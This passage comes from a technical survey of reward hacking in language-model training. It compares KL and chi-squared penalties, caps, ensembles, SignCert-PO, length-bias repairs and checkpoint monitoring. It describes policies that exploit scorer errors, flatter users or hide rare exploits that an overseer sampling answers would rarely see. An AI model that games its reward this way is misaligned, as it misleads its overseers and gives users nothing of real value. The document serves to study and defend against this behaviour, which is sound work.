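The algorithm gives each reward model a weight. It raises the weight when the model's average score is below the target and lowers it when the average is above the target. The weight can become negative, and the policy then loses reward for scoring higher. A looser version only requires each average to be at least its target, theta_i. This may be easier to train, but a score can rise above its target while the policy optimizes the other rewards.

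As with a cap, finding the right targets requires some measure of true quality. Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how much the model's reply overlapped with the reply a person had given, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. The average of several other automatic measures stood in for true quality, and it rose and then fell as either reward increased. The best pair of targets differed from the targets found for each reward separately, so an overseer can't safely calibrate correlated reward models one at a time. Finding the pair took several training runs. They also propose a search that adjusts the targets during a single run, but it still needs regular checks of true quality.

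Even a well-chosen target sets only the average score. In the flattery example, ordinary, good and flattering answers had scores of 1, 2.5 and 3 and true values of 1, 3 and 0. A policy that gives 80% good and 20% flattering answers has the same average score, 2.6, as one that gives 20% ordinary and 80% flattering answers, but the first has an average true value of 2.4 and the second 0.2. The behaviour-supported paper found a milder form of this problem in constrained training. The constraint held the proxy reward near its threshold, but the gold score kept changing, and the shifting weights made training less stable.

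### A steeper penalty for rare answers

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, base a penalty on how well the scorer works before training begins. Let corr be the correlation between proxy and true reward over the reference model's answers, and let s_proxy and s_true be the standard deviations of the two rewards. If corr is positive and the policy gives only answers that the reference model could also give, then

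true gain / s_true ≥ (1 / corr) × [ proxy gain / s_proxy − sqrt((1 − corr²) × chi²) ]

Both gains are relative to the reference model, and chi² is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of distance:

chi² = average over the policy's answers of [ policy(y | x) / reference(y | x) ] − 1

On the reference model's answers, the score consists of a part that follows true value and a leftover error that is uncorrelated with it. Moving the policy can raise the average leftover error by at most its standard deviation times sqrt(chi²). Any further gain in score must come from better answers. Training should therefore maximise

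average score − lambda × sqrt(chi²), with lambda = s_proxy × sqrt(1 − corr²)

At a correlation of 0.9, lambda is 0.44 times s_proxy, and at 0.5 it is 0.87 times s_proxy.

The chi-squared penalty differs most from the KL penalty on rare answers. If an answer becomes 1,000 times as common, each time the policy gives it adds log 1,000, or 6.9, to the KL divergence and 999 to the chi-squared divergence.

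The table compares the ideal policies for the two running examples. In the first, an exploit with a probability of 0.1% scores 10, and in the second, flattery with a probability of 5% slightly outscores good advice. The KL rows use whichever beta gives the highest true value, and the chi-squared rows use the recommended lambda, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.41.

| Example | Penalty | Ordinary (%) | Good (%) | Exploit or flattery (%) | Average true value |
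|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | No training | 89.9 | 10.0 | 0.1 | 1.20 |
| Exploit | KL, beta = 2.2 | 74.5 | 20.6 | 5.0 | 1.36 |
| Exploit | Chi-squared | 0.0 | 89.9 | 10.1 | 2.70 |
| Flattery | No training | 85.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 1.15 |
| Flattery | KL, beta = 0.8 | 40.3 | 30.9 | 28.9 | 1.33 |
| Flattery | Chi-squared | 0.0 | 59.3 | 40.7 | 1.78 |

The chi-squared penalty gives a much higher true value in the first example because it lets the policy strongly favour good answers before the rare exploit takes over. It helps less with flattery, which was already so common that the policy could produce much more of it with little penalty. Both policies still give more bad answers than the reference model.

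A real overseer would have to estimate the correlation from human ratings of the reference model's answers, after centring the scores. Random noise in the ratings lowers the estimate and so makes the penalty stronger, which is a fairly safe mistake. If the raters share the scorer's biases, the estimate is too high and the penalty is too weak.

For chatbots, the measured advantage of the chi-squared penalty over the KL penalty is small. Laidlaw and colleagues tested both, using a large reward model as the gold standard. The starting model scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. The best KL penalty raised the score to 16.81, and the best chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.94. Results with the chi-squared penalty also varied less between random seeds. But the team needed the gold score to choose the best strength for each penalty.

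Penalizing changes to a model's actions is equivalent to penalizing changes to the situations they lead to when the model gives a single reply. The choice may matter more for AI agents that take many steps, because small changes to each action can lead to very different situations. In a simulation of insulin dosing, training with a penalty on changes to the resulting patient states improved on the starting policy, but training with a penalty on changes to individual actions did not. The penalty on states requires training an additional network to estimate the divergence.

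Tang and colleagues use the same divergence to limit the scorer's average error on the policy's answers:

average error ≤ sqrt(1 + chi²) × typical error on the scorer's training data

The typical error is the root-mean-square error, and chi² here measures distance from the scorer's training data. If those data came from the reference model, the multiplier is about 2.9 for best-of-16 and about 22 for best-of-1,000. With a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the error is guaranteed to be at most 0.29 for best-of-16. For best-of-1,000 the limit is about 2.2, which is useless because it exceeds the whole scale. The multiplier also grows if training uses different prompts from the preference data. A penalty on the policy can't correct this because it controls only the answers.

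### Staying within the scorer's training data

Behaviour-supported regularization is meant to identify the answers that the reward model's training data cover. It keeps the layer that predicts the next token, which developers normally remove from a reward model, and trains it on the text in the preference data. The model then produces a score and an estimate of how likely each next token was in those data. During policy training, any token with an estimated probability of zero gets the lowest possible value, while supported tokens keep their usual value.

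The developer has to choose how much weight the network gives to predicting text relative to predicting preferences. A working version also needs a small minimum probability for counting an answer as supported, because a language model's estimated probabilities are never exactly zero. Setting this cut-off low excludes almost nothing, but raising it too far excludes good answers that are unusual.

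The behaviour-supported paper gives good evidence that the scorer is more accurate on supported answers. It paired answers produced during training with the starting model's answers and checked the scorer's preferences against a gold model's. The preferences matched on 75.9% of pairs when the new answers contained only supported tokens and on 58.1% when they didn't. The share of unsupported answers grew as training continued.

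The paper's main experiment trained Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, against scorers of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. With behaviour-supported regularization, the gold score kept rising with all three scorers and ended higher than with a KL penalty, constrained training or an ensemble of four scorers. Ono and colleagues got less consistent results when they tested the method. It was the best method for one summarisation policy, with a win rate of 78.3%, but reached only 63.1% for another, where ordinary training reached 89.9%.

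Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking describes a related method, DR-PO, which returns training to informative points in the preference data. The policy then trains more on text that resembles what the scorer has already processed.

Keeping the model within the preference data doesn't remove errors that the scorer learned from that data. If labellers often preferred flattering answers, the data covers such answers well and the method doesn't lower their high scores. New prompts are a separate problem, because the preference data may not cover any answer to them.

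### When rare answers get enormous scores

A KL penalty can fail completely if the scorer occasionally makes enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as

U = V + X

where V is true value and X is the scorer's error. They show that the outcome of training depends on how quickly very large errors become rare. A distribution of scores is heavy-tailed if, for every a > 0,

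exp(a × t) × P(U > t) → infinity as t → infinity

In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme scores become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. A distribution with P(U > t) = 1/t² is heavy-tailed, while bell curves and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

Their first theorem says that if the reference model's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target M and any KL budget epsilon, however small, there is a distribution with

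average score > M and KL divergence < epsilon

The proof multiplies the probability of all scores above a high threshold t so that they total c/t, where c is the desired gain. Each of these scores is worth at least t, so together they add about c or more to the average. The cost in nats is approximately

(c / t) × log[ (c / t) / P(U > t) ]

If P(U > t) = 1/t², scores above one million initially have a probability of one in a trillion. Raising that probability to 1 in 100,000 adds at least 10 points to the average score. The resulting KL divergence is about 0.00001 × log(10,000,000), or 0.00016 nats, so even at beta = 1,000 the penalty would be only about 0.16 points. A larger beta doesn't solve the problem, because a higher threshold allows the same gain with a smaller KL divergence.

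The same gain requires far more KL divergence when the tails are light. If P(U > t) = exp(−t), the average score is 1. Keeping only the answers that score above 10 raises the average to 11, with a KL divergence of 10 nats. Shifting probability gradually towards higher scores reaches 11 with the smallest possible divergence, 7.6 nats, which is still roughly 50,000 times as much as in the heavy-tailed example. The second theorem shows that a limit on KL divergence always limits the average of a light-tailed quantity, and that the possible gain shrinks to zero as the limit does.

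A third theorem extends the heavy-tailed result to language models, where a scorer grades the finished text. Combining these results, Kwa and colleagues conclude that if true value is light-tailed but the scorer's errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed, some policies have

average U → infinity, KL divergence → 0, and average V no higher than the reference model's

They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the worked example, the policy exploits the reward model in one of every 100,000 answers and otherwise behaves almost exactly like the reference model. An overseer who read 1,000 answers would have about a 1% chance of finding an exploit, and users would get almost no benefit from the training.

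None of these results requires V and X to be independent. The reassuring theorems do. If true value and error are independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, then average V → infinity as beta → 0. The paper also studies a simpler kind of optimisation, similar to best-of-N, that keeps only answers with a score of at least t. With independent errors, the results as t → infinity are

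heavy-tailed errors: average of V, given U ≥ t → ordinary average of V

light-tailed errors: average of V, given U ≥ t → infinity

The heavy-tailed case also requires true value to have a sufficiently lighter tail than the error. In the light-tailed case, the error's tail must shrink faster than any exponential, as a bell curve's does, and true value must have no upper limit.

It is a strong assumption that a scorer's errors are independent of an answer's true value. Suppose true value follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scorer makes no errors on very good or very bad answers, but on answers between −1 and 1 its errors have a standard deviation of 2. These errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value. Almost all the highest scores still go to middling answers, so the answers that score above a threshold have an average true value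 below 1, however high the threshold is. Errors caused by length and flattery also depend on the answer's content. Kwa and colleagues think this dependence may explain why Gao and colleagues found overoptimization even if their scorers had light tails.

The heavy-tailed theorem proves that harmful policies exist, but training may not find them. An algorithm can reinforce only the answers that the policy produces, and an answer with a probability of one in a trillion would almost never come up. Training is more likely to reach such an answer if a series of small changes leads to it and each change raises the score. According to the paper, it is more likely that reward and KL divergence would both grow, which could still improve true value.

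### Measuring the tails

An overseer can look for heavy tails by scoring many sampled answers and checking how quickly the highest scores become rare. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models. They used one based on Pythia 1.4B to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve. So did Starling 7B's scores on 16,000 shorter texts written by a Llama chat model. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to interpret, with one outlier that could point to a heavy tail. The chat model's texts are more relevant, since a real policy doesn't start from random tokens.

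The team also searched for token sequences that Starling scores very highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and its natural log probability under the chat model was about −1,340. A policy that used it 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 points for 13 nats of KL divergence from the chat model, so it is a very poor exploit.

These results suggest that neither scorer had the extreme errors needed for catastrophic Goodhart, but they can't rule such errors out. A sample of 16,000 answers has only a 1.6% chance of including one that occurs once in a million, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible text. Both scorers are also old and fairly small, so developers should repeat the test on the scorer they plan to use, with answers from their own reference model. The original test took about 13 hours on a single graphics processor.

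### Capping each answer or only the average

A ceiling on each score prevents this failure because it makes the tail light. If no answer can score more than 10 points above the average, giving such answers once in 100,000 replies adds at most 0.0001 points. To gain 5 points, the policy would have to change at least half of its answers, which requires far more KL divergence and is much easier for an overseer to notice.

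Limiting only the average score does not help. If developers apply a sigmoid to the policy's average score instead of to each answer's score, one answer in 100,000 can still score a million and bring the sigmoid's output close to its maximum. After that, the policy can improve its objective only by reducing the KL penalty, so training favors keeping its other answers the same as the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues argue that all nearly optimal policies for this objective gain almost no true value.

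The same reasoning applies to constrained training that minimises KL divergence while holding the average score at a target. If the scores are heavy-tailed, the model can reach the target with the least divergence by producing rare outputs with enormous scores. The rewards that Moskovitz and colleagues used for conversations had natural upper limits, but most learned reward models don't, so an overseer should cap each score before setting a target for the average.

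A fixed limit on KL divergence has a related weakness. Kwa and colleagues describe a policy that can improve its answers, use an exploit more often, or find an exploit with a higher score. Once the policy reaches the limit, it can still raise its average score by finding a more extreme exploit, without increasing the KL divergence. They think true value would probably end up near its starting level, though they don't prove this.

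Capping is a poor choice when the true reward is heavy-tailed. A system that trades shares, for example, should treat a ruinous loss as worse than a large one. This objection is weaker for a chatbot's answers, since a preference score of a million is much more likely to be an error than a measure of quality.

### Disagreement between scorers

Distance is an indirect sign that a score may be wrong. Developers can look for a more direct sign by training several scorers and checking whether they agree. If r_1 to r_K are the scores that K reward models give an answer, two common ways to combine them are

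worst case: min(r_1, …, r_K)

uncertainty-weighted: mean(r_1, …, r_K) − w × variance(r_1, …, r_K)

The developer chooses the number of scorers and, for the second formula, the weight w. The scores must also share a zero point, because the arbitrary offsets discussed earlier would otherwise affect the result.

Suppose four scorers give a good answer 3.0, 3.2, 2.9 and 3.1, and give an exploit 9, 1, 2 and 8. The exploit has the higher mean, 5 compared with 3.05. Its minimum is 1, compared with 2.9 for the good answer, so the worst-case rule rejects it. Its variance is 12.5, so the uncertainty-weighted rule rejects it when w is above about 0.16. With a smaller w, the policy still learns the exploit.

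Coste et al. (2024) report in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that cautiously combining the scores of several reward models always reduced overoptimization in PPO training. Adding a small KL penalty prevented overoptimization without lowering performance. Their tests used a gold reward model in place of human judgment.

Ensembles did less well in other experiments. In the behaviour-supported paper, policies trained against four scorers still overoptimised with either formula. Ono and colleagues tested the uncertainty-weighted rule with three smaller scorers whose combined size matched that of a single scorer. On summaries, the ensemble did worse than ordinary training for all four policies. The smallest policy's win rate fell from 15.7% before training to 6.1% afterwards, and larger scorers didn't help.

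Ensembles fail when their members make the same mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, because a policy can still exploit a misleading feature that every scorer rewards. Scorers trained on the same preferences inherit the labellers' biases, and they can all misjudge unfamiliar answers in similar ways.

Suppose each of four scorers overrates one exploit in ten. If their errors are independent, all four overrate the same exploit only once in 10,000 cases, so the minimum score will usually expose the error. If half of each scorer's errors come from a shared cause, all four are wrong together in about 5% of cases, and adding more scorers that share this cause barely changes that figure. Scorers with different pretraining, training data and labellers are therefore likely to be more useful than extra copies that differ only in their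 random seed.

Weight averaging takes less compute than running several scorers separately. Developers train reward models with the same structure, average their parameters, and run the result as a single model. Averaging may cancel some of the models' individual errors, but the developer no longer knows which answers the models disagreed on. WARM, the version that Fu and colleagues tested, delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. Averaging also preserves any bias that all the original models share.

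A single scorer can also provide an uncertainty estimate. AdvPO computes one from the scorer's hidden state, the internal numbers behind its score, and lowers the reward where the estimated uncertainty is high. It needs the scorer's original training data, which the developers of many public reward models don't release.

### Discounting updates that could easily reverse

SignCert-PO, a method from Ono and colleagues, needs neither several scorers nor the original training data. It works with GRPO and other algorithms that compare the answers in a group. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average. Training makes an answer more common if its advantage is positive and less common if it is negative, so a scorer that gets the sign wrong pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

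The method calculates how little the scorer would have to change to reverse that sign. If h is the scorer's hidden state for the answer and h_mean is the group's average, the smallest change to the scorer's final weights that could flip the sign is

radius = |A| / |h − h_mean|

where the lower bars mean ordinary distance. An answer has a small radius if it barely beats the average even though its hidden state is very different from the others. Training then replaces the advantage with

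adjusted advantage = A × (1 − epsilon / radius)

When epsilon is 0.2, an answer with an advantage of 2 at a distance of 4 has a radius of 0.5 and an adjusted advantage of 1.2. A second answer, with an advantage of 0.5 at a distance of 5, has a radius of 0.1 and an adjusted advantage of −0.5. Ordinary training would make the second answer more common, but SignCert-PO makes it less common.

The developer sets epsilon indirectly, by choosing the share of answers in each batch whose updates should reverse. In one test this share was 40%. If the original scores were right, reversing that many updates is a drastic intervention, so the developer needs to check the choice against some outside measure of quality.

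The table shows how often each policy's answers scored higher than human-written ones under a gold model. The first four columns of figures are for summaries and the last two are for general instructions. Dr.GRPO is the ordinary training algorithm that SignCert-PO builds on.

| Method | Pythia 1B | Qwen 1.5B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 3B | Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
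| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Dr.GRPO | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Uncertainty-weighted ensemble | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| Behaviour-supported | 40.4 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO has the highest win rate in five of the six columns and takes about as long per training step as Dr.GRPO. It helps the smallest summarisation policy most. Its 1.3-point lead over Dr.GRPO for the largest summarisation policy is smaller than the variation between runs. On the instruction task, the larger Qwen policy gained 2.9 points over its starting level, which is also within the variation between runs. Several results for the ensemble and behaviour-supported methods come from a single run.

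Ono and colleagues chose the settings for every method by gold win rate, an advantage an overseer wouldn't have. SignCert-PO also doesn't replace the KL penalty. At beta = 0.001, the gold score collapsed with or without SignCert-PO, while at 0.005 and 0.01 the combination did better than the penalty alone. SignCert-PO helped most when the scorer had relatively few training comparisons, and less as the number grew.

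Like the dropout estimates used for grouping scores, the radius does not detect a stable bias. If a scorer strongly favours flattery, a flattering answer gets a large advantage and usually a large radius, so SignCert-PO treats the update as reliable.

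## Removing known biases and retraining the reward model

A reward model's consistent preference for long or flattering answers can persist despite caps, KL penalties and checks for disagreement between scorers. The overseer then has to correct the scores or retrain the model. Developers have tried these fixes mostly on length bias, because a program can easily count tokens.

### Subtracting a length penalty

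The simplest repair charges a fixed price per token:

corrected score = r(x, y) − alpha × (number of tokens in y)

A length penalty subtracts alpha points per token, so it needs token counts and a value for alpha, but no new labels. Suppose a scorer gives a 300-token answer 5 points and a 200-token answer 4.5. With alpha at 0.001, the corrected scores are 4.7 and 4.3, and the longer answer still ranks higher. With alpha at 0.01, they are 2.0 and 2.5, and the shorter one ranks higher. A length penalty can therefore reverse a wrong ranking, which a cap can't do. But it can just as easily reverse a correct one, because we can't tell from the scores how much of the half-point lead came from length.

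*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested this penalty on a 7-billion-parameter chatbot. Its judge, GPT-4, also tends to favour long answers, so it compared policies only at similar average lengths. The penalty improved the answers at a given length, but it removes only a straight-line relation between score and length. If the first 200 tokens of an answer are useful and the rest are padding, a single alpha penalises every token equally. The relation also changes during training as the policy's answers change, so an alpha right at the start may be wrong later.

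### Separate scores for quality and length

Chen and colleagues prefer to separate length from quality while the reward model is training. Their method, ODIN, gives the network two output layers, or heads. One produces a quality score and the other a length score, and the usual preference loss applies to their sum. A second loss pulls the two apart:

length loss = |corr(quality score, tokens)| − corr(length score, tokens)

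Lowering this loss pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards zero and makes the length score follow length closely. A third loss penalises overlap between the two heads' weights. The developer then discards the length score and trains the policy on the quality score.

ODIN needs only token counts and ordinary preference comparisons, of which it used 22,000. The correlation between score and length fell from 0.451 to −0.03, while accuracy on held-out comparisons fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Some bias toward longer answers remained. The quality score agreed with people on 82.4% of the pairs where they preferred the longer answer, but on only 45.4% of those where they preferred the shorter one. People chose the longer answer in 66% of the pairs, so the quality score must have ranked it higher in about 73%, compared with about 78% for the ordinary scorer. The change is probably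 small because ODIN measures correlation across a batch of different prompts, while each comparison is between two answers to the same prompt.

Eight students who compared answers of similar length preferred the ODIN policies to policies trained with a length penalty. But Fu and colleagues' ODIN policy, described earlier, won none of its comparisons after one epoch. Removing the reward for length doesn't protect a policy from the scorer's other errors. Giving another bias its own head would require a numerical measure of that bias for every training answer, which is much harder to get for flattery than for length.

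### Projecting out a feature

Projection corrects a finished reward model. The developer scores a set of answers, measures several features of each one, and fits the scores as a weighted sum of the features plus a remainder. If g_i is the fitted weight of feature i and f_i(x, y) is its value in an answer, then

repaired score = r(x, y) − g_i × f_i(x, y)

If the fit shows that 100 extra tokens add 0.8 points when the other features stay the same, the developer subtracts 0.8 points per 100 tokens. The size of this correction is estimated from the data, unlike that of an ordinary length penalty. The method needs scored answers and feature measurements but no preference labels. Instead of a weighted sum, *One Bias After Another* uses linear probes, simple predictors that read a feature from the scorer's hidden state, and *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025) fits a smooth curve of score against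 length.

On the answers used for the fit, the repaired score always has a weight of exactly zero on the targeted feature, and the other weights stay the same. This follows from the algebra, so finding a zero there is not evidence that the repair worked.

*Reward Bias Substitution* identifies two further problems. First, the fit can mix differences between prompts with differences between answers to the same prompt. For example, hard questions may draw long answers and high scores, even though the scorer doesn't favor the longer of two answers to the same question. Policy training depends on comparing answers to the same prompt, so the developer should collect several answers per prompt and subtract each prompt's averages before fitting. Second, projection changes the spread of the scores, which has the same effect as changing beta. Rescaling the repaired scores to their original spread removes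 this effect.

### Adding counterexamples to the training data

Developers can also retrain the scorer on comparisons in which the biased feature doesn't predict the winner. RewardExplainer, covered earlier, does this by adding suspicious features to rejected answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes another method, RRM, which reuses answers written for other prompts and always labels them as losing to answers written for the current prompt. A polished reply to the wrong question then loses to a plain reply to the right one, so polish alone no longer predicts the winner. RRM needs the original comparisons but no new human labels. Its guarantee depends on that labeling rule and on assumptions about what causes people's choices. It probably helps less with flattery, which often depends on the details of a user's question.

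A simpler version is to balance the lengths of preferred and rejected answers in the training data. In earlier experiments that Chen and colleagues summarise, changes to the training data either made the reward model less accurate or left its scores substantially correlated with length. Balancing can also overcorrect. Some leading reward models now favour shorter answers, which *Reward Bias Substitution* attributes to their developers' efforts to control length in the training data. This preference makes the models worse at ranking a long, correct maths solution above a short, wrong one.

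### Retraining on the current policy's answers

All of these repairs can become outdated as the policy starts writing answers unlike those in the scorer's data. The direct solution is to have people compare answers sampled from the current policy, retrain the scorer on those comparisons, and then continue training the policy. This is the most expensive repair because every round needs new labels. If the labellers like flattery, the new labels will also reinforce that bias.

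In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) try to update the scorer without new labels. Their method, R2M, passes the policy's own hidden states to the scorer along with the answer. An added attention layer picks out useful information from these states, and its influence grows during training. After each policy update, R2M treats the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt as a winner and a loser. It then trains only the attention layer and the scoring head on these pairs, which limits the computation needed. The training loss also includes a term that widens the gaps between scores, because answers to the same prompt become more alike during training.

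Adding R2M to a standard training algorithm raised the win rate by between 5.2% and 8.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and by 6.3% on Reddit summaries. Huang and colleagues also prove that if the hidden states contain useful information, the upper bound on the scorer's error is lower than for an ordinary scorer, though this doesn't guarantee that the actual error is smaller.

R2M can help a scorer keep up with changes in the policy's answers, but its labels come from the scorer's own ranking. In the flattery example, R2M would label the flattering answer the winner and train the scorer to prefer it by a wider margin. Correcting that mistake requires judgments from a source other than the scorer.

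### How removing one bias can strengthen another

Repairing a reward model can remove the targeted bias and still make the policy worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* is named for the case where a policy stops exploiting one feature and relies more on another. This can happen because features such as length, confidence and flattery are correlated with each other and partly with quality.

The paper's simplest model shows how. Suppose the reference model's features follow bell curves, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the score is a weighted sum of them with weights c_k. The ideal policy then has

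average of feature j = (1 / beta) × sum over k of corr(j, k) × c_k

Suppose the scorer gives length, confidence and accuracy a weight of 1 each, and only accuracy has true value. Longer answers tend to hedge, so length correlates at −0.5 with confidence. They also tend to be somewhat more accurate, so length correlates at 0.3 with accuracy. Confidence and accuracy are uncorrelated. The table gives the ideal policy's averages at beta = 1, in standard deviations from the reference model's averages.

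| Feature | Original scorer | After removing the reward for length |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Confidence | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Accuracy | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Removing the reward for length makes the answers shorter, as intended. It also doubles the rise in confidence, although the scorer's weight on confidence hasn't changed. The reward for length had encouraged hedged answers, which partly offset the reward for confidence. Accuracy falls because the longer answers were somewhat more accurate.

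Removing one feature from the reward can also shift features uncorrelated with it if the developer holds the KL divergence at a target. With three equally weighted features, removing one lets the policy move about 22% further along each of the other two for the same divergence, which increases both accuracy and confidence.

The paper classifies repairs by what happens to the trained policy:

| Change in true reward | Untargeted biases stay the same | An untargeted bias changes |
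|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Overcorrection can happen because the developer subtracted too much, in which case a partial correction would help, or because the feature reflects real quality, in which case even a small correction does harm. The outcome can also depend on the answers used to estimate the correction. In one simulation, shifting only the targeted feature's average value in those answers changed the result from a contaminated success to harmful substitution.

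### Why a fixed test cannot certify a repair

The paper's main theorem is that no test on a fixed audit distribution can reliably distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the auditor knows the true reward of every answer in it. The proof keeps the audit answers, the scorer, the repair and the true reward the same, and varies only the reference model.

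The three features in this example are length, confidence and quality. The scorer adds them up, but only quality has true value. The repair removes length. The table gives four reference models and the results at beta = 1. It follows the paper's construction but reverses the sign of the correlation between length and confidence, so confidence rises instead of falling. The paper counts a change in either direction as substitution, even a fall that an overseer might welcome.

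| Reference model | Length–confidence correlation | Length–quality correlation | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| C | −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

An auditor gets identical results in all four cases, because the audit uses the same answers and scores. Knowing the answers' true rewards doesn't help, since the audit contains no information about which answers a particular policy will move towards. Adding test categories doesn't help either if the answers are fixed in advance.

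The theorem shows that a fixed test can't guarantee success, but not that such tests are useless. It also assumes that the audit answers come from a different source than the reference model. If they come from the reference model and beta is known, the auditor can estimate the trained policy's behaviour by weighting each answer by exp(score / beta). The estimate is poor when training favours answers too rare to appear in the audit sample.

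### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

To test for substitution in real training, the researchers used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, against the 8-billion-parameter Skywork V2 scorer. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the score per 100 tokens and ran each setting for 600 steps with each of four random seeds. The table compares the runs without a penalty to those with the 8-point penalty.

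| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

AUROC is the probability that the model states more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means its confidence is uninformative. TriviaQA asks factual questions that the model answers in its own words. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have approved the repair.

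Training without a penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their starting levels, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the damage, though how it did so is less clear. The paper explains the damage by saying that a length penalty discourages hedging and that reward models score confident answers higher. But stated confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy fell by 15 percentage points. Shorter answers may also have given the model less room to work out or recall a fact, in which case part of the decline would be an ordinary overcorrection. The experiment covers only one pairing of policy and scorer.

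Flattery is another plausible substitute. The researchers analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be at fault. Answers that sided with the writer were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty could favour them. But the measured rate of sycophancy didn't change significantly in the GRPO runs. A correlation between two features is a reason to track both, but it doesn't prove that training will replace one with the other.

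### What published repairs have shown

The team also retested two published repairs, the length curve and the linear probes, on five reward models using best-of-N. On AlpacaEval, the curve cut the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all answers. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter ones, and for three of them this preference was stronger than their original length bias. Length-controlled win rates fell for two reward models and rose for two others, and accuracy on school maths fell by 3.6 percentage points for one. The probes did better, improving results for four of the five reward models.

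A survey of 30 published repairs, including these two, found none with enough evidence to certify success. Five lowered true reward in at least one setting, although for the curve and the probes the drop appeared only in the new tests. Another 12 improved the trained or selected answers, but their published results don't show whether a stated list of other biases changed. For the remaining 13, the results don't include the effect on true reward after training or selection. None of the 30 has a published measurement of the confidence of the resulting answers. Many of these repairs may work well, but the published results can't rule out substitution.

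### Testing a repair on the answers it produces

The paper's remedy is to test the answers that result from using the repaired scorer. An overseer can do this as follows:

1. List the biases to track before making the repair. Include at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and add any that a bias search has found in this scorer.
2. Choose at least two reference models with different origins, including the one intended for training.
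3. For each, run best-of-N or a short round of reinforcement learning with the original scorer and again with the repaired one. Use the same prompts and settings, and report the spread of scores before and after the repair.
4. Compare the two sets of answers on every listed bias and on correctness. Use questions with known answers where possible, and otherwise a judge that doesn't share the scorer's instructions or training data.
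5. If true reward falls, repeat the test with a quarter, half and three-quarters of the correction. If none of these does better than the original scorer, the feature probably reflects real quality.
6. If the size of the correction came from a set of audited answers, estimate it again from a different source, such as human instead of AI judgments, and check that the outcome is the same.

The overseer also has to allow for chance. With 1,000 factual questions and accuracy near 50%, the margin of error on the difference between two policies is about 4.4 percentage points, which is small enough to detect the fall on TriviaQA but not a fall of 3 points. Tracking many biases makes false alarms more likely. If each of ten independent measures has a 5% false-alarm rate, there is a 40% chance that at least one will falsely suggest substitution. The paper's method allows extra false alarms to avoid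 missing real changes, but an overseer can repeat a suspicious test with new seeds before rejecting a repair.

By a second theorem, these measurements are enough to classify a repair. This nearly restates the definitions, because the classes depend on exactly the quantities that the test measures. The theorem also assumes that the overseer can measure true reward, but questions with known answers cover only part of it. Averages can also hide changes, such as when the policy becomes more confident about medicine and less confident about history.

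The procedure's main limit is that it tracks only the listed features. A good result means, in the paper's words, "no substitution within the measured panel". The repair will still pass if the policy has moved to an unlisted habit that doesn't lower measured correctness.

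## Detecting score exploitation during training

Even a carefully repaired scorer can have faults that become visible only when a policy exploits them, so the overseer has to examine the policy's answers at each checkpoint during training.

### What to record at each checkpoint

The overseer sets aside a few hundred prompts that the policy never trains on, and has every checkpoint answer them. Five kinds of measurement are useful:

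- **Proxy reward:** the average score, its spread and the highest scores.
- **KL divergence:** the policy's distance from the reference model.
- **Win rate:** how often an independent judge prefers the checkpoint's answer to the starting model's, with a tie counted as half a win. The judge should compare each pair twice, with the order reversed, because some judges favour whichever answer comes first.
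- **Human spot checks:** a random sample of answers, plus some of the highest-scoring ones.
- **Feature drift:** changes in length, stated confidence, agreement with the user, and phrases that the starting model rarely used.

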